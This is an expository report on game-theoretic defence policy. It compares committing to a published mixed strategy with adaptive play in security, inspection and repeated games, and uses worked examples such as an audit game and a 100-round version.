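# Committing to a published defence policy in repeated games against attackers who learn it

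## The defender's problem and the terms used to describe it

A defence policy is a rule for allocating limited protection across places and times. Police forces, tax offices and arms inspectors need one because they cannot guard every target or inspect on every occasion. They also repeatedly face the same opponents, or the same kinds of opponent, and these opponents learn. For example, a smuggler notices which crossing is unstaffed on Sundays, and a regular fare dodger learns roughly how often inspectors check tickets.

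Game theorists, who study decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide, have asked what such a defender should do. The defender can decide afresh each day, hoping to keep the attackers guessing, or fix a policy in advance, let the attackers know it, and follow it even on days when something else looks better. Committing to a known policy can leave the defender better off under certain conditions, even though it gives the attackers information.

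### Scarce guards and many rounds

The simplest models cover a single round. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes a game in which an attacker picks one target from a list and a defender assigns guards to some of the targets. A target's coverage probability is the chance that it is protected when attacked. The defender may not be able to cover every combination of targets. An air marshal who flies out, for example, must also fly back. Suppose there are three targets and only two possible assignments, one covering the first and second targets and the other covering the second and third. If the defender chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the coverage probabilities are 1/2, 1 and 1/2.

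A payoff is a number that expresses how good an outcome is for a player, and each player tries to make its own average payoff as high as possible. If the attacker strikes a target with coverage probability *c*, the defender's average payoff is

*c* × (payoff if covered) + (1 − *c*) × (payoff if uncovered),

and the attacker's average has the same form, with the attacker's own payoffs put in. Korzhyk and colleagues assume that cover always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They do not assume that one side's loss equals the other's gain. An attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack, or about its propaganda value, and neither need matter much to the defender.

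Inspection games add time to the defender's problem. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) analyses a version in which an inspector has a fixed number of inspections to use over a larger number of periods, and the other side can count the visits. Once the inspector has used the last inspection, the other side can safely commit violations. Researchers have applied such games to arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution. One of von Stengel's examples is a series of thefts of nuclear material that together provide enough for a bomb.

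A small case shows what the inspector is up against. Take three periods, one inspection, and a violator who wants to break the rules once. Success brings the violator 1, and getting caught costs 1. An inspector who always came in the first period would leave the other two open, and the violator would collect 1 for certain. Von Stengel's formula gives a better schedule:

- In the first period, inspect with probability 1/4.
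- In the second, if the inspection is still unused, inspect with probability 1/3.
- In the third, if it is still unused, inspect for certain.

A violator who violates in the first period succeeds three times in four, for an average gain of 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2. If the violator waits for the second period, there is a 1/4 chance that the inspection has already been used and the violation is safe. Otherwise the average gain is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, so the total is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3, which is also 1/2. Waiting for the third period, and violating only if the inspection has already been used, yields 1/2 as well. So even a violator who observes every inspection cannot average more than 1/2.

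### Policy, commitment and adaptive play

The three-line schedule is a policy, meaning a complete rule that gives the probability of each defender action after each possible history. Game theorists have long called such a rule a "strategy". Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces this usage to John von Neumann's work of 1928, in which a strategy is a plan of action for every contingency that the player can observe. In a mixed strategy, the player chooses an action at random, with stated probabilities. "Inspect with probability 1/4" is a mixed strategy for one period, and the schedule combines several of these.

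Commitment means that the defender binds itself to a policy before the attacker acts and follows it even when deviating would give a better result. According to Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, the player who commits must be unable to backtrack, and the other player must see the commitment before choosing. In adaptive play, the defender instead chooses what looks best in each round and makes no binding promise about later rounds.

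The word "adaptive" can mislead, because a committed defender may also react to events. The inspector above, for example, raises the probability of a visit from 1/4 to 1/3 after a quiet first period. Unlike an adaptive defender, a committed defender chooses its reactions in advance and cannot revise them.

A defender who publishes a mixed strategy reveals the odds of each action, but the attacker must still act without knowing which one the defender will take that day. Conitzer distinguishes this commitment to a lottery from drawing an action at random and then committing to it, which would let the attacker see the result of the draw and respond to it.

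A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, so neither player could gain by changing only its own strategy. Myerson gives the usual reason for taking the concept seriously. If everyone believed a prediction that was not a Nash equilibrium, at least one player would have reason to act differently, which would make the prediction wrong.

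### The audit game

The audit game is a small example that shows most of what commitment can and cannot do. The defender chooses whether to inspect, and at the same time the attacker chooses whether to attack. Each cell in the payoff table lists the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

| | Attack | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **No inspection** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Inspection** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

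The numbers come from an example in Korzhyk and colleagues, who present them as a matrix without a story. Conitzer uses the same example. This report adds the inspector and attacker to make the numbers easier to remember. An inspection lowers the defender's payoff by 1, and an attack lowers it by 2. The attacker gains 1 from an attack that meets no inspection and nothing from one that does. The attacker's payoff of 1 for refraining under inspection fits the story less well, but it could represent a firm that earns a clean certificate when the inspector finds nothing wrong.

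An inspection in the audit game does not limit the damage from an attack. The defender loses 2 to an attack whether or not the inspector is there, so an inspection can be worthwhile only by deterring the attacker. Most inspection games are different. In von Stengel's game, the inspector wants to inspect when the other side violates and not when it complies, while the other side wants to comply when inspected and violate when not. One player therefore always has a reason to switch, and in the only Nash equilibrium both players randomise. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) contains the same result for a general two-player version. The audit game also breaks the assumption in security games that cover helps the defender once an attack is under way. Results about one kind of game therefore need to be checked before they are applied to another.

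The audit game has no such circle, because the defender's best response is the same whatever the attacker does. Suppose the attacker attacks with probability *q*. The defender's average payoff is *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 3 = 3 − 2*q* without an inspection and *q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × 2 = 2 − 2*q* with one. Not inspecting gives the defender exactly 1 more for every *q*, so in a Nash equilibrium the defender never inspects. The attacker then gets 1 from attacking and 0 from refraining, so it attacks. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore no inspection and attack, which gives the defender a payoff of 1.

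That is a poor result for the defender. If it inspected and the attacker refrained, the defender would get 2 and the attacker would still get 1. But a defender who expected the attacker to refrain would skip the inspection and get 3, and the attacker, anticipating this, would attack. Announcing an inspection does not help either because, as Conitzer observes, a player in the defender's position who merely says it will take the less rewarding action can always gain 1 by backing out, so the other player ignores the statement. An adaptive defender who considers only the current round repeats this reasoning and gets 1 each round, less than it could get by binding itself to a suitable lottery.

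### How the attacker comes to know the policy

Commitment works by influencing an attacker who knows the defender's policy, and the attacker can learn that policy in several ways. The most direct is an announcement, in which the defender publishes its probabilities. In the inspection game that Michael Maschler studied in 1966, for example, the inspector announces a mixed strategy and commits to it. The attacker then doesn't need to estimate the probabilities and only has to decide whether to believe the announcement.

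An attacker may instead watch the defender's actions, including on days when it does not attack, and estimate the probabilities from that record. The record is always a sample, so the estimate is uncertain. Six inspections in twenty days suggest an inspection probability of 0.3, but a defender who inspects with probability 0.2 or 0.4 would also produce such a record fairly often.

Other attackers never see the guards and learn only from their own gains and losses, by trying actions and favouring those that have worked well. A burglar who learns this way finds out about the houses he has tried but nothing about the patrols in the next street. Such an attacker may end up behaving as if it knew the policy without ever forming a belief about it.

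The last possibility is that the attacker does not know the policy at all. Korzhyk and colleagues mention undercover officers, whom outsiders can hardly observe, and attackers who have no insider to ask and find surveillance too costly. They suggest that a model in which both sides choose at once may then be more accurate. An attacker who can see the policy can respond to it without knowing the defender's payoffs, but the defender must know the attacker's payoffs to predict that response. An attacker who cannot see the policy has to predict what the defender will do, and for that it needs the defender's payoffs. Korzhyk and colleagues find this second requirement much harder to justify in practice.

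### Where the ideas come from

The idea of a player who moves first and cannot take the move back comes from economics. In 1934 Heinrich von Stackelberg published the book translated into English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (2011). He revisited Antoine Augustin Cournot's model of two firms that choose their output at the same time, and let one firm, the leader, choose before the other, the follower. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. Firms that choose at the same time make 4 units each and earn 16 each. A leader that fixes its output at 6 earns 18, because the follower's best response is to make 3. Once the follower has settled on 3, however, the leader would earn even more by cutting its output to 4.5, so its advantage depends on being unable to change its output.

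Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear deterrence, argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A seller who can see the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) distinguished an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, from a threat, which fixes a reaction to what the other side does. A defence policy can contain both. He also explained why a defender might want its policy known. In a game of pure conflict, a player randomises so that the opponent cannot anticipate its choice. When the two sides have some interest in common, as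 when both would prefer that no attack took place, a player is often more concerned that the other side predict its behaviour correctly.

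## Why committing first can pay in a single round

In the audit game, a defender can gain by being predictable. In the game's only Nash equilibrium, the defender does not inspect and the attacker attacks, which gives the defender a payoff of 1. Suppose the defender instead commits to inspecting with probability *p*, and the attacker learns *p* before choosing. The attacker's average payoff is then 1 − *p* from attacking and *p* from refraining, so the attacker attacks if *p* is below 1/2, refrains if it is above 1/2, and is indifferent at 1/2.

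The defender gets 1 − *p* if the attacker attacks and 3 − *p* if the attacker refrains. Since more inspection lowers both payoffs, the best commitment is the smallest *p* that still deters an attack. This is *p* = 1/2, which gives the defender 2.5, provided that an indifferent attacker refrains.

| Inspection probability | Attacker's choice | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
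| 0 | attack | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | attack | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | refrain (after a tie) | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.51 | refrain | 2.49 | 0.51 |
| 1 | refrain | 2 | 1 |

Inspecting too rarely is worse for the defender than never inspecting. At a probability of 0.4, inspections use resources but deter nobody. Always inspecting deters attackers but uses more resources than necessary.

The half-and-half mix is not a best response to anything the attacker might do, because inspecting half the time lowers the defender's payoff by 0.5 whether the attacker attacks or refrains. Against an attacker who refrains, for example, the defender would get 3 by never inspecting but averages 2.5 with the mix. The attacker's switch from attacking to refraining, however, raises the defender's payoff by 2. In a Nash equilibrium, the defender takes the attacker's choice as given, so it counts only the loss from inspecting. A defender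 who commits can also count the gain of 2, because its choice of *p* determines what the attacker does.

*On the value of commitment* (Letchford, Korzhyk and Conitzer, 2014) proposed separate measures for the benefit of committing to a single action and the benefit of committing to a lottery. In the audit game, committing to a single action raises the defender's payoff from 1 to 2, and committing to a lottery raises it to 2.5. Part of this gain comes from the attacker, whose payoff falls from 1 to 0.5.

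### Why the best commitment never does worse than a Nash equilibrium

The solution above is a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. In the definition that Korzhyk and colleagues use, the attacker has a best response planned for every mixed strategy the defender might choose, and breaks ties in the defender's favour. The defender anticipates these responses and chooses the mixed strategy that gives it the highest payoff. That payoff is the Stackelberg value, the most a defender can get by committing first to a mixed strategy that the attacker observes.

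The Stackelberg value is at least as high as the defender's payoff in any Nash equilibrium. If the defender commits to its mixed strategy from a Nash equilibrium, every action the attacker used in that equilibrium is a best response. The defender's equilibrium payoff is its average payoff over those actions, weighted by how often the attacker took each one. Under commitment, the attacker picks whichever of its best responses is best for the defender, so the defender gets at least that average. Committing to a different mix may give it more.

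The argument applies only to the best commitment to a lottery. A rock-paper-scissors player who commits to rock will lose, but Conitzer notes that one who commits to playing each action with probability one third gives the opponent no advantage.

Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, extended the comparison to correlated equilibria and showed that the defender can do at least as well by committing. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions from a lottery known to both players and privately tells each player which action to take, and neither can gain by disobeying. Suppose the mediator tells the attacker to refrain. The attacker can work out the probability that the defender was told to inspect, and refraining is a best response to that probability. The defender could commit to inspecting with the same probability without a mediator.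 The same holds for every other instruction the attacker might receive. The defender's payoff with the mediator is an average over these instructions, so at least one of the corresponding commitments does at least as well.

Von Stengel and Zamir compare whole ranges of possible payoffs, so their result does not depend on the attacker breaking ties in the defender's favour. However, it requires two players, and most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more.

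### When the attacker is indifferent

An indifferent attacker has no obvious reason to choose the action that is better for the defender. In the audit game, the attacker is indifferent when the defender inspects exactly half the time, and the defender then gets 2.5 if the attacker doesn't attack but only 0.5 if it does.

The usual justification for assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour is that the defender can make the attacker strictly prefer to refrain while giving up almost none of its own payoff. Inspecting with probability 0.51 does this and gives the defender 2.49. A probability of 0.501 gives 2.499, and the payoff approaches 2.5 as the probability falls towards 1/2. Without the assumption, however, no mix would be best, because the defender could always do better by moving closer to 1/2. Korzhyk and colleagues therefore treat the assumption as a way to make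 the optimum well defined. Von Stengel and Zamir showed that, for almost all payoff tables, the highest payoff a committed defender can get when ties are broken in its favour equals the highest it can approach when the attacker breaks them against it.

The value is therefore secure in most games, but the mix that attains it may be unstable. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an optimal commitment unstable if the attacker has another best response to it that leaves the defender worse off. They show that if payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the optimal commitment is unique and is either a stable single action or an unstable mix.

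*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2016) studies games without accidental ties, in which each single action of the defender has only one best response. It proves that if committing to a single action is optimal in such a game, that action and the attacker's reply already form a Nash equilibrium. If they did not, the defender would have another action that did better against the same reply, and could shift a small amount of probability to it without changing the reply. This would raise the defender's payoff, so the original commitment would not have been optimal. An optimal commitment that beats every Nash equilibrium in these games must therefore be a lottery over several actions. Together with the result of Bulinski and colleagues, this means that in almost every game where the best commitment brings a real gain, the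 best mix leaves the attacker indifferent between a reply the defender wants and one that hurts the defender.

A sensible defender would keep some distance from that edge. At an inspection probability of 0.51, an attacker who attacks by mistake or out of spite loses only 0.02, while the defender's payoff drops from 2.49 to 0.49. At 0.6, the attacker loses 0.2 by attacking, and the defender still gets 2.4 if the attacker holds off. The defender gives up 0.09 to make the attacker's loss ten times as large. Bulinski and colleagues recommend robust methods of this general kind, in which the defender plans for an attacker who may choose any nearly optimal reply.

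Some defenders cannot adjust their coverage probabilities freely. Suppose a guard can protect two buildings only together, and the buildings look identical to the attacker. Their coverage probabilities are then always equal, so no small change in coverage will steer the attacker to the building where the defender would prefer the attack. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (2018) raises this problem for games in which schedules restrict the guards. In such games, the defender may be unable to achieve the payoff predicted by the strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

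### Finding the best mix

A little algebra was enough to solve the audit game. In 2006 Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method that works for any two-player game with a finite table of payoffs. The defender solves one linear program for each action the attacker could take. A linear program is a problem of maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums.

The program for an attacker action *a* asks which mix is best for the defender among those to which *a* is a best response. Let *p*(*d*) be the probability of defender action *d*, and let *D*(*d*, *a*) and *A*(*d*, *a*) be the payoffs of the defender and the attacker. The defender

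- maximises the sum over *d* of *p*(*d*) × *D*(*d*, *a*),
- subject to the sum of *p*(*d*) × *A*(*d*, *a*) being at least the sum of *p*(*d*) × *A*(*d*, *b*), for every other attacker action *b*,
- with probabilities that are not negative and add up to 1.

If *a* is not a best response to any mix, the program has no solution and the defender ignores it. Of the remaining programs, the defender chooses the one with the highest maximum.

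The audit game needs two programs, one for each attacker action. For "attack", the defender maximises 1 − *p* subject to 1 − *p* ≥ *p*. This requires *p* to be at most 1/2, so the best choice is *p* = 0, which gives 1. For "refrain", the defender maximises 3 − *p* subject to *p* ≥ 1 − *p*. This requires *p* to be at least 1/2, so the best choice is *p* = 1/2, which gives 2.5. The defender therefore commits to *p* = 1/2, since 2.5 is the larger maximum.

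Computers can solve linear programs quickly, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game belongs to a class of problems for which, as Conitzer explains, computer scientists usually give up hope of an efficient method. So the best commitment is at least as good for the defender as any Nash equilibrium and is also easier to compute.

### Guards and targets

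The payoff table can be too large to write out. Ten guards who can each stand at any one of 100 targets have more than 17 trillion possible placements, and each would need its own row. In the security games of Korzhyk and colleagues, payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard is there, so a defender's mix matters only through the probability that each target is covered, and the full table isn't needed. A schedule is a group of targets that one guard covers at the same time. If every guard can cover any single target, the defender can achieve any coverage probabilities that add up to no more than the number of guards.

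One example has three targets, A, B and C, and one guard. The attacker gets 1 from attacking an unguarded target and 0 from attacking a guarded one. The defender gets 0 from an attack on an unguarded target, and 1, 2 or 3 from catching the attacker at A, B or C respectively. The defender therefore does best when the attacker picks C and the guard is there. But the attacker will choose C only if the guard is no more likely to be there than at A or B, so the probability of guarding C can be at most 1/3. The best commitment covers each target with probability 1/3, and if the attacker then picks C, the defender's expected payoff is 3 × 1/3 = 1.

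Without commitment, the only Nash equilibrium again has the guard cover each target a third of the time. The attacker strikes A, B and C with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which makes the guard equally useful everywhere, and the defender gets 6/11 (about 0.55). Commitment nearly doubles this with the same coverage, because the defender can exploit the attacker's indifference between the targets. By shifting the published coverage slightly, to 0.34 at A, 0.34 at B and 0.32 at C, the defender makes C strictly the attacker's best target and gets 0.96.

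### Where the gain shrinks or disappears

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the defender neither gains nor loses by publishing its mix. The attacker's best response to a published mix is also the one that harms the defender most, so the defender can get at most its maximin value, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the attacker does. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that it gets this same amount in every Nash equilibrium. The audit game is different because the two sides' interests overlap. The defender's maximin value there is only 1, from never inspecting, while its Stackelberg value is 2.5.

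Leonardos and Melolidakis found the same equality in a wider class of games, where a player who gains by changing its action never helps the other side. Security games fall outside this class because an attacker who switches from a well-guarded, sensitive target to an unguarded, unimportant one may leave both sides better off.

Korzhyk and colleagues studied security games in which the attacker strikes one target. They proved that if a guard who can cover a schedule can also cover any subset of its targets, then every coverage that is optimal for a committed defender is also the defender's strategy in some Nash equilibrium.

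If an optimal commitment left the attacker with more than the lowest payoff the defender could hold it to, the defender could raise the coverage of all the targets the attacker likes best, by amounts that kept them equally attractive. The defender can set these amounts exactly because it is free to drop targets from a schedule. The attacker would still choose among the same targets, and the defender would do better at each of them, so the original commitment could not have been optimal. An optimal commitment must therefore minimise the attacker's payoff. In security games, the coverages that do this are exactly those that occur in Nash equilibria.

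Without that freedom the result can fail badly. In another of their examples a single guard covers either A and B together or C and D together, with these payoffs:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender, with guard / without** | 10 / 9 | −2 / −3 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| **Attacker, with guard / without** | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |

The attacker never wants C or D, so a defender who does not commit sends the guard to A and B every time. B is then the better target for the attacker, and the defender gets −2. A committed defender sends the guard to A and B only half the time. The attacker then expects 3.5 from either target and breaks the tie by choosing A, which gives the defender 9.5. The other half of the time, the guard watches targets that nobody will attack. As in the audit game, this looks pointless on the day, but the defender does it because committing to it changes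 the attacker's choice.

If the guard can leave out part of a schedule, the best commitment is to cover A and B together two thirds of the time and B alone the remaining third. The attacker then expects 3 from either target, and an attack on A gives the defender 9⅔. By the theorem, this coverage is also part of a Nash equilibrium. But in a Nash equilibrium the attacker must strike B, because a defender who expected any chance of an attack on A would cover A all the time. The defender's Nash payoff is still −2.

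The theorem equates coverages, not payoffs, so it does not prove that commitment is worthless in security games. It removes a risk for the defender, because the published Stackelberg coverage is still a best response to an attacker who never saw it, as long as that attacker behaves as in a Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues also show that any equilibrium strategy of one side forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other, so it does not matter which Nash equilibrium the attacker plays. The audit game lacks this protection. If the attacker has not seen the inspection odds and attacks anyway, inspecting half the time yields 0.5, while never inspecting would have yielded 1.

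A real defender's schedules determine whether it has this insurance. Police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport have it, because each covers one place. Air marshals do not, because they must fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but would then have to commit to doing nothing if that flight were hijacked, and the attacker would have to believe it.

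### How often the two coverages differ

Korzhyk and colleagues tested how much the schedule condition matters by generating random games with ten targets, 1,000 for each combination of settings. They drew integer payoffs between −10 and 10 and varied the number of guards, the size and number of schedules, and the number of targets the attacker could hit at once. For each game they computed an optimal commitment and checked whether it formed a Nash equilibrium with any attacker strategy.

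When the attacker hit one target and each schedule contained one target, the optimal commitment was always a Nash strategy, as the theorem implies. With larger schedules that the guards could not split, it failed to be one in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of schedules grew. This is reassuring for air marshals, who have many possible tours, most with only two flights. However, the experiment used random payoffs rather than real ones, and it counted how often the strategies differed without measuring how much the defender stood to lose.

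When attackers hit two or three targets at once, however, the optimal commitment often belonged to no Nash equilibrium, across a wide range of settings and even when each guard could cover any single target. An example with three targets, one guard and an attacker who hits two targets shows why. The defender loses 11 from an attack on A without a guard and 10 with one. It loses 3 from an attack on either B or C without a guard and nothing with one. The attacker gets 3 from A without a guard and 1 with one, and it gets 2 from either B or C without a guard and nothing with one.

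If the attacker will hit A anyway, guarding it saves only 1, and the guard is more useful elsewhere. In the Nash equilibrium, the guard therefore never covers A and splits its time equally between B and C. The attacker always hits A and either B or C, and the defender loses 12.5 on average. A committed defender instead covers A with probability 2/3 and B and C with probability 1/6 each. This makes A just unattractive enough that the attacker hits B and C, and the defender loses 5. Guarding A is useful mainly as a deterrent, which works only if the attacker knows the defender's coverage.

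## Committing to a whole policy compared with deciding afresh each round

Over many rounds, a defender can commit to a whole policy, not only to a mix of actions. Suppose the two sides in the audit game see each other's past actions. There are then four possible histories before the second round and sixteen before the third. Counting the first round, the defender must plan for 21 situations in a three-round game. It has 2²¹ deterministic plans, or about two million, and can also choose among them at random.

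The number of complete policies in a repeated game of fixed length is enormous but finite. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024) point out in *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games* that one can therefore rewrite such a game as a single-round game in which each player picks a complete policy at the start. Von Stengel and Zamir's result then applies to whole policies, so the best commitment gives the defender at least as much as any Nash or correlated equilibrium of the repeated game.

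The reasoning is the same as for one round. In any equilibrium, the defender's behaviour follows some policy, even if it adapts to events. The defender could commit to that policy without giving the attacker a reason to change its response, and it may do better by committing to a different one.

A committed defender can still react to events, as the inspector with three periods did, and reacting can greatly reduce the defender's losses. Phetmanee, Sevegnani and Andrei compare "static" and "dynamic" defences against an attack through a web browser in *Rational Verification in Repeated Security Games*. In their two-round illustration, the attacker first lures a user to a malicious site, which works 40% of the time, and then exploits a flaw in the browser, which works 75% of the time. The defender loses 200 from a breach and 3 from blocking malicious sites. A defender who does nothing loses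 0.4 × 0.75 × 200 = 60 on average. One who blocks sites in the second round only if the lure has worked loses 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average.

The example shows the value of reacting, not of avoiding commitment, because the defender can publish the rule "block if the lure has worked" and follow it like any other. But reacting accounts for less than half of the saving, since a defender who always blocked in the second round would lose only 3. In a ten-round version, Phetmanee and colleagues found that replacing the best static defence with the best dynamic one lowered the expected cost from 45.0 to 28.5 and the chance of a breach from 10% to 7.5%.

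The argument for commitment assumes that the attacker knows the policy and that the defender cannot back out of it. It also assumes that the attacker best-responds over the whole game, taking account of how its actions now will affect the defender's actions later. A defender who decides afresh each round can use only threats and promises that it will still want to carry out when the time comes. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues note in *Stackelberg POMDP* (2026) that, because of this restriction, a party who offers contracts can get less than it could by committing in advance.

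### One hundred rounds of the audit game

Suppose the defender and the attacker play the audit game 100 times, and both know when it ends. In the last round, an adaptive defender has no later rounds to influence, so it does not inspect, and the attacker attacks. Nothing that happens in round 99 can change this, so both play round 99 the same way, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The defender gets 1 per round, or 100 in total.

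A defender who commits to inspecting with probability 1/2 in every round averages a total of 250. The attacker's choice in one round does not affect the inspection probability in the next, so the attacker can do no better than respond to each round separately, and it refrains from attacking. The defender's total falls between 240 and 260 about 96% of the time. Inspecting with probability 0.51 avoids the attacker's tie between attacking and refraining, and gives the defender an average total of 249.

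These totals show how much depends on the conditions:

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's average total |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Attacks every time | 100 |
| Committed to inspecting half the time | Knows the policy and refrains | 250 |
| Committed to inspecting half the time | Attacks one time in ten, by mistake or out of spite | 230 |
| Committed to inspecting half the time | Does not know the policy and attacks every time | 50 |

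The committed defender does better than the adaptive one if the attacker attacks in fewer than three quarters of the rounds. But if the defender can drop the policy, it will skip the inspection in the last round. The attacker will foresee this, and the total falls back to 100.

The 100-round game also has Nash equilibria that give the defender more than 100, but they depend on threats it would not want to carry out. Suppose the defender never inspects unless the attacker attacks in one of the first 49 rounds, after which it inspects half the time for the rest of the game. An attacker who waits 49 rounds and then attacks in the other 51 gets 51. One who attacks at once gets 1 and then averages 0.5 over the other 99 rounds, for a total of 50.5. So the attacker waits, and the defender gets 49 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 198. But if the attacker did attack early, carrying out the threat would lower the defender's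 payoff by 0.5 a round, so an adaptive defender would not do it.

No policy, even one that reacts to the attacker's behaviour, can raise the defender's average above 2.5 a round against an attacker who best-responds. An attacker who tosses a coin in every round averages 0.5 whatever the defender does, so a best response must earn the attacker at least that much. The two players' payoffs add up to at most 3 in every cell of the table. The defender can therefore average at most 2.5, which it already gets by inspecting half the time.

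### Patience as a substitute for commitment

A defender without commitment may do well if the game has no known last round. Under the folk theorem, equilibria between patient players in such games can produce any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff its opponent can force on it. In the audit game these lowest payoffs are 1 for the defender and 0.5 for the attacker, so some equilibria bring the defender close to 2.5.

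In one such equilibrium, the defender inspects every round and the attacker refrains, which gives the defender 2 per round. If the defender ever skips an inspection, the attacker attacks in every later round. Skipping raises the defender's payoff by 1 in that round and lowers it by 1 in each later round, so the defender keeps inspecting if it values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now.

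Getting more than 2 is harder. The attacker must refrain in some rounds even when it knows that no inspection will come, and the defender must punish it if it attacks. Returning to the one-round equilibrium would not punish the attacker, because it gets 1 a round there. The defender must instead inspect about half the time for a while, and because this lowers its own payoff, it needs an incentive to carry out the punishment. Patient players can sustain such an arrangement, but they can also settle on equilibria that give the defender barely more than 1, and repeating the one-round equilibrium for ever is always an equilibrium too. Unlike a defender who can commit, one who decides afresh each round therefore depends on which equilibrium the players reach.

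Patience doesn't help in a game with a known end if the one-round game has a single equilibrium, as the audit game does. Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna proved a folk theorem for games of fixed length. Collina and colleagues note that it requires each player to have a one-round equilibrium with a higher payoff than the other side can hold that player to, but the defender in the audit game has no such equilibrium.

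### Policies that use threats and rewards

In other games, the defender gains a great deal by reacting to the attacker. Collina and colleagues use the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, commitment doesn't help the leader. The follower gains by defecting whatever the leader does, so the leader does best to defect too and gets 1. Over many rounds, the leader can make its cooperation depend on the follower's.

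A linear program finds the highest average payoff the leader can achieve in this way. It chooses how often each of the four pairs of actions occurs, provided that the follower averages at least what it could get if the leader tried to minimise the follower's payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 1. Under the best plan, the follower always cooperates, while the leader defects two thirds of the time and cooperates the remaining third. The follower then averages 1 and the leader 4⅓. For the audit game the same program gives 2.5, which confirms that threats and rewards add nothing there.

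Collina and colleagues turn the frequencies into a policy by ordering the rounds from worst to best for the follower. If the follower departs from the plan, the leader punishes it as harshly as possible for the rest of the game. The follower keeps to the plan because departing from it would forfeit the better rounds still to come.

Applied to 100 rounds of the audit game, the recipe has the defender announce that it will not inspect in the first 49 rounds and will inspect in all of the last 51, but that after any attack it will inspect half the time until the end. The attacker earns 51 in total if it never attacks and 50.5 on average if it attacks in the first round. It therefore refrains even in the 49 rounds it knows are unguarded, and the defender gets 249.

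This policy works only against an attacker who plans 100 rounds ahead. One who thinks only about the present round will attack immediately. Inspecting at random with probability 0.51 gives the defender the same total and works even if the attacker only compares payoffs within a round, so this simpler policy is the better choice in games like this one.

The attacker may also fail to best-respond if the policy is too complex. Collina and colleagues show that finding a best response to an arbitrary policy is computationally hard, even if the policy runs quickly. Their policies avoid this problem because the follower can easily work out that it should comply. Over *T* rounds, these policies fall short of the theoretical limit by an amount proportional to 1/*T*, though the shortfall may be very large when there are many actions. A randomised version does not have this dependence on the number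 of actions, but its shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/*T*^0.25. Ignoring constants, 10,000 rounds reduce the first shortfall to 0.0001 and the second only to 0.1. With three players, even finding an approximately optimal commitment is computationally hard, which matters to a defender who faces several attackers.

A simpler kind of reacting policy looks back only one round. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense*, study a defender who keeps shifting protection among several targets. Under a zero-determinant strategy, the defender chooses its next action with probabilities that depend on what both sides did in the previous round. It sets these probabilities so that the long-run average payoffs satisfy an equation of the form

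α × (defender's average) + β × (attacker's average) + γ = 0,

whatever the attacker does. The defender can choose the weights α, β and γ, within limits. With α = 0, for example, it fixes the attacker's average payoff at a constant. Such strategies do not exist in every game, and the defender in the audit game has none.

A zero-determinant strategy is a policy the defender can commit to, so it cannot beat the best commitment. In simulations of a network of connected devices, Cheng and colleagues found that the strategy came close to the best commitment and sometimes matched it. They recommend the strategy mainly because it is easy to compute. With *K* targets, its computing time grows in proportion to *K*³, while their program for the best one-round-memory policy can take time proportional to 2 raised to the power *K*³. They regard this exponential time as inherent in optimal commitment for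 repeated games. That is hard to reconcile with the survey of results by Collina and colleagues, which lists fast methods for two-player games of both fixed and unlimited length. Those methods use policies with longer memories, so the exponential time seems to come from restricting memory to one round.

A second set of simulations is more relevant to attackers who do not best-respond. A client hired a worker who switched between honest and malicious behaviour every 10, 20 or 50 rounds. The optimal commitment is optimal only against an opponent who responds as the model assumes, and this worker did not. The zero-determinant strategy gave the client a higher average than the optimal commitment when the worker started out malicious, and steadier results when the worker started out honest.

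### Retaliating when the culprit is uncertain

A promise to retaliate is hard to design when the defender cannot be sure who attacked. In 1998, the US Department of Defense blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where it found only a room full of servers. The intruders were two sixteen-year-olds in San Francisco and an eighteen-year-old Israeli. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, recount this case and model the problem.

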